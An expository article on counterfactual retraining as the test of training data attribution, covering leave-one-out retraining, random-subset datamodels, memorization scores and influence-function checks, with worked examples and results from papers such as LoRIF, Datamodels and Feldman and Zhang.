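# Counterfactual retraining as the test of where a model's behaviour came from

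## What it means for training data to cause a behaviour

Counterfactual retraining tests whether part of a machine-learning model's training data caused one of the model's behaviours. Researchers train the model again with that part of the data removed or changed, keep the rest of the procedure the same, and compare how the two models behave. If a chatbot repeats a false claim, and a second chatbot trained without a certain batch of web pages does not, the pages probably helped cause the behaviour. The method belongs to training data attribution, a field that tries to trace what models do back to the examples they learned from. Researchers in the field mostly have practical aims, such as finding mislabelled examples, working out what to pay the owners of copyrighted texts, or finding the documents behind a model's toxic output.

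### From data to weights

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Given some text, it returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. Each step, called a gradient step, takes a batch of text, computes how badly the current weights predict each next token (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run is one execution of this procedure from start to finish, and it produces one model.

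Developers train models in stages. Pretraining, by far the longest, uses text gathered mostly from the web and yields a general text predictor. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts about 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text in some 3.1 billion documents. A short middle stage adds 34 billion tokens, and post-training adds 1.6 billion in 1.7 million documents, or roughly one token in 2,900 of the total. These proportions alone don't show whether a given habit of the finished assistant came from post-training or pretraining data.

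Training runs include deliberate randomness, chiefly in the initial weights and the order of the data. The software draws both from a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. In the experiments in *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution methods, runs with the same seed have the same initial weights, shuffling of examples and division into batches. Developers also save the model's state at intervals as checkpoints, from which training can resume. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), for example, takes the checkpoint of a small OLMo model at gradient step 90,000 and looks for documents that the model had memorised by then.

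A released model's weights are fixed and carry no record of their sources. Each training step changed a large share of the weights at once, and later steps overwrote earlier changes, so nobody can tell from the weights which document was responsible for which number. Models do reproduce some training texts nearly word for word when someone supplies the opening, but even an exact copy comes with no indication of its source. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that reproducing some texts does not mean models "contain" their data in the sense that any arbitrary piece of it can be retrieved.

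### The outcome of training as a function of the data

Some notation makes the causal question exact. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) fixes a learning algorithm and an input, and considers the outcome of training a model on a dataset S and evaluating it on that input. We can write this outcome as f(S).

The measurement can be any number that represents the behaviour under study, such as the loss on one particular text or the share of a thousand test prompts that draw a flattering answer. Ilyas and colleagues, who worked with image classifiers, recorded the gap between the model's score for the correct class and its highest score for a wrong one. They chose this over recording only whether the model got an image right, partly because a right-or-wrong result discards information about the model's confidence. If removing training data weakens a behaviour without eliminating it,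 a graded measurement shows the change, but a yes-or-no measurement can miss it.

Now let R be some part of S, perhaps one document or perhaps a million. The effect of R is

f(S) − f(S without R).

If 30% of answers flatter the user after training on all the data, and 10% do after training without R, the effect of R is 20 percentage points. When the measurement is a loss, a negative effect means that R helped the model predict the text, because lower loss means better prediction.

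An effect in this sense depends on the measurement, the rest of the training data and the training algorithm. The same documents can have a large effect on one measurement and none on another. A document adds little where others already supply the same information, and a larger model, or one trained with a different learning rate, may learn different things from the same text. So "this document caused the behaviour" is shorthand for a claim that specifies all three.

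Because training involves chance, Ilyas and colleagues treat f(S) as a random variable. Two models trained on identical data with different seeds may disagree sharply on a particular input. The quantity of interest is therefore a difference between averages over many runs. A single pair of runs gives only a noisy estimate of that difference, and the noise increases with the variation between runs. On this view, a released model is one draw from a distribution of models that the same data and procedure could have produced.

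### Why resemblance does not settle it

Searching the training data for text that resembles an output is easier than retraining, but it does not establish where the model got the output. OLMoTrace, built by Liu, Blanton and colleagues, searches the full 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds per response. It finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the data, keeps the rarest, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by their relevance to the conversation. In one demonstration, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool displayed training documents containing the same words. Such documents are useful for checking a fact, but Liu and colleagues warn against reading them as having a causal effect on the output.

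*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution that people confuse. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports the output. A contributive attribution points to a training source that influenced the model to produce it. The difference shows in the paper's formal definition of an exact match, which takes the output and a source and returns 1 if the words of the output appear in the source. The definition doesn't involve the model, so even a web page written after training ended could count as a match.

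Suppose a model states that a certain lighthouse opened in 1874, and three training documents give that date: an encyclopedia entry, a scanned local newspaper and a travel blog. The blog happens to have the model's sentence word for word. A search would put the blog at the top. Suppose one then retrained with various documents left out, many times each, and averaged the probability that the model gives the right year. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

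| Training data | Probability of "1874" | Effect of what was left out |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 | |
| Without the blog | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Without the encyclopedia entry | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Without all three | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Here the matching document had almost no effect on whether the model stated the fact. There are few ways to write a short sentence about a lighthouse and a date, and the blogger and the model arrived at the same one. The blog might matter much more under a different measurement, such as the probability of that exact sentence. The table also shows that the documents can substitute for one another, since removing all three has a much larger effect than removing any one.

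Real experiments have produced mismatches of this sort, at least in small models. To study verbatim completion, Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases where it produced exactly the next 25. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, they collected about 150,000 such sequences, deleted every exact copy from the data, and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed as many as 40% of the deleted sequences. The researchers checked a few of these at random and found that each had near-duplicates in the data that the filter had missed. A search for the source of those completions would therefore have found an exact match in the original data, even though models trained without that match could still produce them.

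A search for matching text can also miss training data that did cause an output. The same researchers took a post about tokenization that was too recent to be in the models' training data, made up to 2,000 copies of it, and replaced tokens at different places in each copy with random ones. After fine-tuning on copies with about half the tokens replaced, a model with only half a billion parameters could recite the original. A search for long matching phrases would have found nothing, although the fine-tuning data had certainly caused the recitation. Worledge and colleagues also point out that attribution methods sometimes flag training texts as influential when their content has nothing to do with the output.

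Searching or reading the training data can show what is in S, but not what effect R had. Three billion documents are too many for a person to read, but even reading every document in a set of three hundred would leave the effect unknown. The effect also depends on f(S without R), the outcome of a training run that never took place, and no document in S reports that outcome. Finding the effect of R requires carrying out that run or estimating its result.

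### In what sense retraining is the gold standard

Retraining serves as the test of attribution because it carries out the intervention that the other methods estimate. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, sort most attribution methods into two families: some train models on several versions of the data, and others compute scores from gradients, which also determine the training steps. The best-known member of the second family is the influence function. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe it as an approximation to the effect of removing an example, useful because retraining once for every example is infeasible. As *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes, researchers usually justify an improved method by its agreement with targets such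 as leave-one-out retraining.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes such a check. It corrupts facts in the training data, swapping Italy for Canada, for example, so that models learn falsehoods with a known origin. Each attribution method then ranks the training examples by their estimated influence. To test whether the top-ranked examples caused the false answers, the benchmark deletes the top ten for each entity, retrains the model, and counts how often it still gives the false answer. Deleting the examples picked by the attribution methods lowered that rate more than deleting those picked by baseline methods.

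Calling retraining the "gold standard" claims too much if one forgets which question it answers. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) calls retraining averaged over runs an important target, but denies that it is the only ground truth for explaining what one particular trained model does. This seems right. In the lighthouse example, retraining assigns the blog an effect near zero because the model learns the date from the other documents anyway. Yet in the original run, training on the blog post may have helped put the date into the weights. A developer deciding which documents to drop next time can ignore that and should go by the retrained models. But a near-zero effect may mislead someone who asks how these particular weights came to produce this particular sentence. Ilyas and colleagues say explicitly that their framework describes the whole class of models a procedure can produce, not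 any specific member of it.

### Case deletion in statistics

The idea of leaving data out to see what changes is older than machine learning. In 1949 the British statistician Maurice Quenouille proposed correcting the bias of an estimate by recomputing it on subsamples of the data. John Tukey extended the technique in 1958 to measure an estimate's variability, and named it the jackknife, after a rough tool with many uses. The standard version drops each observation in turn, recomputes the estimate, and examines how much the results vary. Its purpose is to assess the reliability of the estimate rather than the role of any particular observation.

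Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how much a single observation affects a linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of variables to an outcome. He deleted one case, refitted the coefficients, and calculated how far they had moved relative to their statistical uncertainty. His main example was a dataset relating six economic variables to American employment in each year from 1947 to 1962. Deleting 1951 moved the coefficients most, with a score of 0.61. The score for 1956 was only 0.23, although that year had the largest studentized residual (the gap between the actual and fitted value, divided by its standard error) and would stand out on a quick inspection. 1951 was not extreme on either of the usual diagnostics alone, and its influence was visible only when they were combined.

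Cook did not have to refit the regression for each year, because in linear regression a little algebra gives the exact result of every deletion from the single fit to the full data. The result is also the same every time, since least squares has no random seed. For neural networks, no formula gives the exact result of training without an example, and two runs on the same data differ. Measuring the effect of a deletion on a language model therefore requires an experiment with a compute budget, whereas Cook's calculation took almost no computation.

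### Three forms of the test

Leave-one-out retraining, which descends from case deletion, removes a single training example, trains the model again, and compares the results. A second method trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a datamodel, a simple and usually linear function that predicts the measured behaviour from which examples are in the subset. Data ablation removes a whole source or kind of data, such as every page from one website or all the computer code, and tests what the model does without it.

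## Leaving out a single training example

Leave-one-out retraining ends in a simple subtraction, but several decisions come before it, and they affect what the result means.

### The procedure

A researcher first chooses what to measure, such as the loss on one particular text. This is best done before seeing any results, because anyone who looks through hundreds of measurements afterwards will find some that changed by chance. The researcher then chooses which example to remove. This can be an example suspected of causing the behaviour, such as the only document that states a certain fact, or one picked at random, which gives a better idea of what a typical example does.

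Removing an example leaves a gap in every batch that contained it, and each way of handling the gap is a slightly different experiment. Leaving the batch one example short keeps everything else in order. But training software usually averages the loss over the batch, so when a batch shrinks from eight examples to seven, each remaining example counts for a seventh of the step instead of an eighth. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in its mathematical version of removal by shrinking the example's own gradient and still dividing by the original batch size. A researcher could instead fill the gap with a different example, but then the comparison measures the effect of a swap. Deleting the example from the shuffled list and moving the later ones up changes the make-up of every batch that follows, which adds differences unrelated to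 the example's content.

The researcher then trains a pair of runs with the same seed, one with the example and one without, and subtracts. When the measurement is a loss, researchers often subtract in the opposite order from the general formula given earlier. The definition in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), for instance, is the loss without the example minus the loss with it, so that a positive number means the example helped. With three seeds, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

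| Seed | Loss with the example | Loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.412 | 3.415 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 3.371 | 3.370 | −0.001 |
| 3 | 3.398 | 3.402 | 0.004 |
| Average | | | 0.002 |

The loss varies far more from seed to seed than it does within a pair. Comparing the model trained with the example under seed 1 to the model trained without it under seed 2 would give −0.042, which has the wrong sign and is about twenty times too large. Pairing removes much of this variation, but the three differences still vary. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes the effect of a removal on any single run as potentially "noisy and idiosyncratic", so it averages over random choices of batches.

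The individual differences are worth keeping as well as their average. In a toy regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions much more scattered. A different point had the largest effect on the average. They also found images of handwritten digits that had a large effect on the spread but a small one on the average, and confirmed this by retraining.

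### Why most single examples have tiny effects

Training minimises the average loss over all N examples, so each example's loss is multiplied by 1/N. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) shows that for models with a single best setting of the weights, removing one example moves that setting by an amount roughly proportional to 1/N. The share of training steps that include a given example also shrinks as N grows. A run that passes three times over 1,024 sequences in batches of eight has 384 steps. Each sequence appears in three of them and makes up an eighth of each batch. With 232,585 sequences, the run has about 87,000 steps, and each sequence still appears in only three. Removing an example can have even less effect if it overlaps with others, as the lighthouse documents do.

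Some examples have much larger effects than this suggests. Koh and Liang worked out why for logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of input features into a probability. An example has more influence if the model predicts it badly, and if it pushes the weights in a direction that the other examples do little to constrain. Mislabelled examples usually meet the first condition, because the model learns the correct label from the rest of the data. A document containing a fact that appears nowhere else in the data plausibly meets the second.

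Koh and Liang's hospital example shows how strongly a single training example can influence a prediction. They trained a logistic regression on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, picked at random, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. These figures are estimates, because Koh and Liang did not retrain the model without each patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have revealed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child.

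In image classification, *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) similarly reports that most training images had little effect on predictions, and that a small fraction accounted for most of the large effects. The influential images shown in the paper look ambiguous or possibly mislabelled. The paper's estimates also correlated well with the changes measured by actually removing examples. Leave-one-out retraining will therefore probably show almost no effect for a random example, but it may show a considerable effect for one chosen because there is good reason to suspect its influence.

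### Koh and Liang's check on a calculation

Koh and Liang wanted to use influence functions on modern machine-learning models, and they used leave-one-out retraining to check whether the estimates were accurate.

They began with a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss. For each of the 500, they retrained the model without that one image and measured how much the loss on the test image changed. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. This was a favourable case, because the version of logistic regression they used has exactly one best setting of the weights. Retraining on the same data reaches those weights every time, so one run per deletion is enough.

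Koh and Liang also tested the calculation on a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose loss function has a sharp corner. Retraining showed that the calculation considerably overestimated the effects of removing examples. When they recalculated with a smoothed version of the loss, the correlation with the retraining results rose to 0.95. Without retraining, they would have had no direct way to tell which estimates to believe.

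Neural networks were harder. Koh and Liang used a very small one, with 2,616 weights, and trained it on a tenth of the images for 500,000 steps, because repeated retraining took a lot of computation even at this size. To measure the effect of a deletion, they removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn and continued training from the finished weights for another 30,000 steps, rather than retraining from scratch. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

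That number is impressive, but the procedure doesn't reproduce a run in which the deleted image never appeared, because the image had already helped shape the weights from which training continued. The network was also still learning, as a further 500,000 steps lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Some of each measured change may come from this extra training. That would shift the results for all the deletions by a similar amount, which barely affects a correlation but could distort the size of any particular effect. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, studies in 2020 and 2022 found discrepancies between influence functions and exact leave-one-out retraining in neural networks, partly because of variation in the initial weights.

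### The LoRIF experiment

The leave-one-out experiment in *LoRIF* retrains a language model for every removal and averages over many seeds. It compares the paper's own method, LoRIF, which calculates attribution scores with less storage, with an existing method, LoGRA. The researchers used GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, and a fixed set of 1,024 training sequences, each 512 tokens long, from WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. They measured the loss on 487 held-out sequences, called queries. Before calculating any scores, they chose 50 of the training sequences at random for removal.

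For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all 1,024 sequences and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. All 51 runs with the same seed started with the same weights and used the same batches of eight in each of three passes over the data. To leave out a sequence, the researchers deleted it from its batch, leaving seven, and did not shift the later batches. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and used deterministic algorithms. They did this so that, as far as possible, runs with the same seed differed only in which sequence was missing, if any.

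Subtraction gave a change in loss for every combination of query, removed sequence and seed, or about 1.2 million numbers. Averaging over the seeds left 24,350 measured effects, one for each query and removed sequence. The researchers calculated the attribution scores on all 50 full-data models and averaged those too. Then, for each query, they ranked the 50 removed sequences by score and by measured effect, and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when two rankings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The averages over the 487 queries were as follows:

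| Scoring method | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

Both methods clearly predict the outcome of retraining to some degree, but only moderately well. If scores and effects roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution, a rank correlation of 0.4 means the scores put a little under two thirds of pairs of sequences in the right order, compared with half for random guessing.

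The shortfall could come from inaccurate scores or from noise that remains in the measured effects after 50 seeds. Such noise would lower the correlation even if the scores were perfect, and the correlation alone can't distinguish the two causes. The test is also demanding because the removed sequences were chosen at random, so most of the 50 probably have effects close to zero, which are the hardest to rank. Koh and Liang tested only the images with the largest estimated influence on a single test image, so their 0.86 is not comparable with the 0.397 here.

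The intervals in the table come from resampling the queries. They don't cover the uncertainty from the choice of these 50 sequences and 50 seeds, so LoRIF's small advantage over LoGRA is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also points out that a better match with noisy retraining results does not guarantee better retrieval.

### Testing every example

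The LoRIF paper removed 50 of 1,024 sequences. For each seed, testing every example in a corpus of N takes one run on the full data and N further runs, so K seeds take K × (N + 1) runs.

| Corpus | Runs with one seed | Runs with 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,024 sequences in the experiment | 1,025 | 51,250 |
| All 232,585 sequences of WikiText-103 | 232,586 | about 11.6 million |
| The 3.1 billion pretraining documents of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | about 3.1 billion | about 155 billion |

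The computation grows faster than the number of runs, because each run on a larger corpus also takes longer. One run on all of WikiText-103 processes 227 times as much text as one on the 1,024 sequences. With 50 seeds, testing every sequence in the full corpus would take about a million times as much computation as the 2,550 runs did. If the number of seeds stays the same, doubling the corpus quadruples the computation needed to test every sequence.

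But the number of seeds has to grow with the corpus, because the effect of one example shrinks while the variation between runs may not. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that the number of models needed for even a single example rises with the inverse square of the acceptable error. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) considered training pairs of models whose data differed by one example, but rejected the idea because the randomness of training obscured the effect and a separate pair for each example would have taken too much computation. It instead used 400 models trained on random subsets of the data, so that each model provided information about many examples.

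### Questions about one example and questions about many

Leave-one-out retraining works best when someone has a particular example in mind, has reason to expect a large effect, and has enough compute to repeat the training. Suppose a company fine-tunes a small model on 2,000 conversations, and the model starts recommending a product that only one of them mentions. Twenty paired runs without that conversation would probably settle whether it was responsible. The survey describes simplicity as the method's biggest strength, since even laypeople can understand the result and the method applies to any kind of model. Retraining after a sample of removals, as in the LoRIF experiment, can also show how far to trust a method that scores the whole corpus with less compute.

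A near-zero result is harder to interpret because the example may have been irrelevant, the experiment may have used too few seeds, or other documents may contain the same information.

The method is also poor at choosing several examples to remove together, even where noise is not the problem. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) tests it on models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. Leave-one-out retraining measured the effect of each single deletion exactly, and it beat every other method at finding the one example whose removal did the most damage. But when the researchers removed more examples from the top of its ranking, it often did only marginally better than random selection. On average, removing the top two examples raised the test loss less than removing the top one alone. Removing one example had changed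 the structure of the trees, so the effects measured beforehand no longer applied.

Many behaviours of language models, such as a polite tone or a habit of hedging, probably come from thousands of examples that each contribute very little. Removing any one of them would show almost nothing, even if their combined effect is strong. Removing groups makes the effects much easier to see. In another experiment on the full WikiText-103 corpus, the LoRIF researchers deleted the 128 highest-scoring sequences, about 0.06% of the data, for each of ten queries. The perplexity of the queries, which is the exponential of the loss, rose by 0.87 on average, over only three seeds. Deleting the 128 lowest-scoring sequences instead lowered it by 0.07.

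## Training on many random subsets and fitting a datamodel

Each run in leave-one-out retraining gives information about only the example it leaves out. Researchers can instead train many models, each on a different random subset of the data that leaves out thousands of examples, and use every run to study all of them. To estimate an example's effect, they take the difference between the average outcome of the runs that included it and that of the runs that did not. The rest of the data also differs between the two groups, but only at random, like the patients in the two arms of a clinical trial, so these differences average out with enough runs.

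### One pool of runs for every example

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this method to find the training images that a classifier memorises. They measured how much more often a model gives an image its own label when the image is in the training data. A typical photo of a bee scores close to 0, because the other bees are enough to learn from. A mislabelled or very odd one can score close to 1. They measured the influence of a training image on a test image in the same way:

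(share of runs with the training image that classify the test image correctly) − (share of runs without it that do).

Leave-one-out retraining needs on the order of n/σ² runs to estimate this with a standard deviation of σ for each of n training images. For 50,000 images and a σ of 0.1, that is about five million runs. The pooled estimate needs on the order of 1/σ² runs, regardless of the number of images.

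Feldman and Zhang trained each model on a random 70% of the images. Larger subsets are more like the full training set, but fewer runs then omit a given image. They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100 (50,000 small photographs in 100 classes), 4,000 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 2,000 on the much larger ImageNet. Each CIFAR-100 image was therefore in about 2,800 runs and missing from about 1,200. With those counts, the error of a typical estimate is at most about 0.035 by their formula.

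An error of that size would be larger than most influences, and with 500 million pairs of training and test images, some will look strong by chance. Feldman and Zhang therefore kept only pairs from the same class with an estimated influence of at least 0.15, where the training image also had a memorization score of at least 0.25. This left 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100. To check how stable the selection was, they did it twice, each time with a separate set of 2,000 runs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other.

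They also tested the selected training images by removing all of them and retraining 100 times. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the test images that belonged to the pairs, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, so the method had found images that mattered for those predictions.

To save time, Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but they found only 38 memorised images this way, compared with 18,099 by full retraining. The other layers had already learned from every image, including those each subset was meant to leave out.

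### Memorised documents

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* applies the same estimator to text, measuring the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly as its first choice. The researchers used three corpora (news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia), each cut to about 2.1 million documents. For each corpus, they trained 400 models with about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of the documents, so a typical document was included in 100 runs and left out of 300. Document rankings from separate groups of 96 models already agreed closely. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses the same definition of memorization.

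The documents with the highest scores were mostly unusual in form, such as text in capitals, tables and multilingual pages. One news item in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models trained without it. Pages produced from a template scored low. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, those with more duplicates tended to have lower scores, because random subsets that left out an article often included a duplicate of it. If a document has ten near-duplicates, about 94% of random quarters of the data include at least one of them, so most models trained without the document have still seen nearly the same text. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model can't reproduce the document.

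The same 400 models also show which training documents raised accuracy on articles that none of the models had trained on. Training on an Associated Press story about a book by the former Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on an almost identical story from another website by 12 percentage points. Training on one report of a turkey recall raised accuracy on another by 3.6 points. For most articles, no single training document had an effect much above zero, and the researchers saw no relationship between the two documents in pairs with an effect below 2 points.

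### From differences to a datamodel

A table of such differences describes each example separately. Ilyas and colleagues wanted a function that would predict the outcome of training on any subset, and they treated finding it as an ordinary regression problem:

1. Choose a sampling fraction α, such as 0.5, and draw many random subsets that each contain that fraction of the training examples.
2. Train a model from scratch on each subset and record the measurement for a target input. For their image classifiers, this was the gap in scores described earlier, called the correct-class margin, which is positive when the model is right.
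3. Write each subset as an inclusion vector, a list with a 1 for every training example in the subset and a 0 for every other.
4. Fit a linear function that predicts the measurement from the inclusion vector.
5. Test the function on subsets that played no part in the fitting.

The linear function has the form

g(S′) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ,

where xⱼ is 1 if example j is in the subset S′ and 0 otherwise. The weight θⱼ is the amount that example j adds to the predicted measurement. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, one adds up their weights.

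The fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes sense if most training examples have no noticeable effect on a given target. The researchers chose λ separately for each test image, using runs they had set aside. The penalty matters because a regression with tens of thousands of weights can easily fit noise. Without the penalty, 300,000 runs gave worse predictions for new subsets than 10,000 runs with a well-chosen λ.

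Each target input needs its own regression weights, but the same trained models can be used for every target. The researchers only have to evaluate each model on every target and then run a separate regression for each one.

### A case with three images

Suppose the target is a photo of a cat, and the training set has three images that might matter. A shows a very similar cat, B shows another cat, and C shows a dog that looks like the target cat. Three images have only eight subsets, so one can train a model on each. The margins below are invented and leave out run-to-run variation.

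| Images in the subset | Measured margin | Datamodel's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| A | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| C | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| A, B | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| A, C | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B, C | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| A, B, C | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The four subsets with A have an average margin of 1.25, and the four without it average −0.75, so A's weight is 2.0. The same calculation gives 1.0 for B and −0.5 for C. Ordinary least squares gives exactly these weights here, with a θ₀ of −1.0. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.3 would shrink the three weights to 1.4, 0.4 and 0. That discards a real effect of C, but in a set of 50,000 images, most of the small weights that the penalty removes would be noise.

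Every prediction is off by 0.2, because A and B partly substitute for each other and a sum of separate weights can't represent that. The weights can still be more useful than leave-one-out effects. Removing both A and B from the full set of three images lowers the margin by 3.0, from 1.3 to −1.7. The two datamodel weights also add up to 3.0, while the leave-one-out effects, 1.6 for A and 0.6 for B, add up to only 2.2. The weights do better because each one averages an image's effect over subsets with and without the other cat.

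### How well the predictions matched

Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels for two image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. FMoW (Functional Map of the World) consists of satellite images labelled by land use, and the version they used had 21,404 for training. At α = 0.5, they trained 300,000 models on CIFAR-10 and 150,000 on FMoW. They trained more at the other sampling fractions, including 1.5 million CIFAR-10 models at α = 0.1. In total, they trained about four million models.

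Each CIFAR-10 model at α = 0.5 took 17 seconds to train on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The 300,000 runs therefore took about 1,400 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on a machine with eight A100s. That is a tiny fraction of the computation in one frontier training run, but the experiment was possible only because the network was small and the researchers had optimised its training for speed. If each run had taken an hour, it would have needed 300,000 GPU-hours. The researchers also wrote their own regression software, because the input for CIFAR-10 filled about 60 gigabytes and standard software either ran out of memory or was far too slow.

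On new random subsets of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured margins was above 0.99. The evaluation method makes this less surprising. The researchers trained 100 models on each subset and averaged their margins, which removed most of the run-to-run variation. They also combined the results for all the test images, some of which are much easier than others, so a predictor that used only each image's average margin would do quite well.

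A separate comparison looks at each test image on its own and does not average over 100 models. It also shows how much each choice in the method contributes:

| Method | Runs | Measurement | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 25,000 | Right or wrong | 0.028 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Right or wrong | 0.053 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 |
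| Regression with L1 penalty | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 |

The largest gain came from measuring the margin instead of recording only whether the model was right. Ilyas and colleagues prove that at α = 0.5, differences of averages and ordinary least-squares weights become the same, up to a constant factor, as the number of runs grows. The improvement in the last row therefore probably comes mostly from the penalty. Feldman and Zhang wanted to find the few strongest influences, which is easier than predicting the outcome for a whole subset, so the low figures for the difference of averages don't count much against their work.

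Even 0.32 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Much of it comes from chance in training, which no function of the data could predict. A datamodel can predict the average outcome of many runs on a subset very well and still predict any single run poorly.

### Flipping predictions by removing chosen images

Random subsets are a fairly easy test, since they rarely leave out most of the images that matter for one target. Ilyas and colleagues also used datamodels to choose images whose removal should do the most damage. For each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, they ranked the training images by weight and removed the top 10, then the top 20, and so on up to 1,280. They trained 20 models after each removal and estimated how many images they would have to remove for the average margin to fall below zero, meaning that the models get the test image wrong on average.

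Removing 250 or fewer training images, at most half a percent of the training set, was enough to flip the model's prediction for about half of the test images. That figure comes from the paper's detailed results; its introduction gives fewer than 200. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The best method of choosing images without datamodels needed to remove more than 600 to flip the same share.

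The researchers checked these estimates by retraining. At first only 67% of the predictions flipped, so they enlarged each set of removed images by 20%, and 92% then flipped. The reported sizes include this enlargement and are upper limits, because a smaller, untested set might also have worked.

This is much stronger evidence of causation than the correlation on random subsets, because each removal was an intervention on images chosen in advance.

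### Why a linear function can work

Training a neural network is highly nonlinear, and Ilyas and colleagues say they have very little justification for assuming that its outcome depends linearly on which examples are present. There are some partial explanations.

Any function of which examples are present is the sum of a constant and a term for each example, each pair, each triple and so on. A linear datamodel includes only the constant and the single-example terms, so it works well if the others are small. For the three images, the single-image terms account for 97% of the variation in the margin, and the pair term for A and B accounts for the remaining 3%. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, use this kind of decomposition to work out exactly which weights the regression will learn and when the effects of examples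 in a group add up. They also show how to estimate the error of the best linear datamodel without fitting it, using noise stability, which measures how much the outcome stays the same when part of the subset is redrawn at random.

Random sampling also makes the function look straighter. Suppose 1,000 similar images all help with a target, but with diminishing returns. A random half of CIFAR-10 will usually contain between 470 and 530 of them, and even a strongly curved relationship is nearly straight over such a narrow range. Ilyas and colleagues make a similar argument in an appendix, where they interpret the differences between runs with and without each example as the slopes of a function at the point where every example has probability α of inclusion. These slopes approximate the function well near that point, but may do so poorly further away.

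### What the sampling fraction changes

The subset fraction α determines what else is usually in the training data when an example is added or removed. Suppose ten documents state the same fact and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it. Adding one of them then makes a difference only if the subset contains none of the other nine. This happens in one subset in 512 at α = 0.5, and in about 39% of subsets at α = 0.1. A datamodel fitted at α = 0.5 would give all ten documents weights close to zero, even though together they are the only source of the fact.

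Small fractions have disadvantages too. At α = 0.1, each example appears in only a tenth of the runs, and the resulting models are much worse. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.0% with all the data, 89.6% with half of it and 71.6% with a tenth. The datamodel's weights then describe how a poor classifier uses its data. Smaller subsets also make it harder to isolate the effect of two or three images on an unusual target, because so many other images are missing too.

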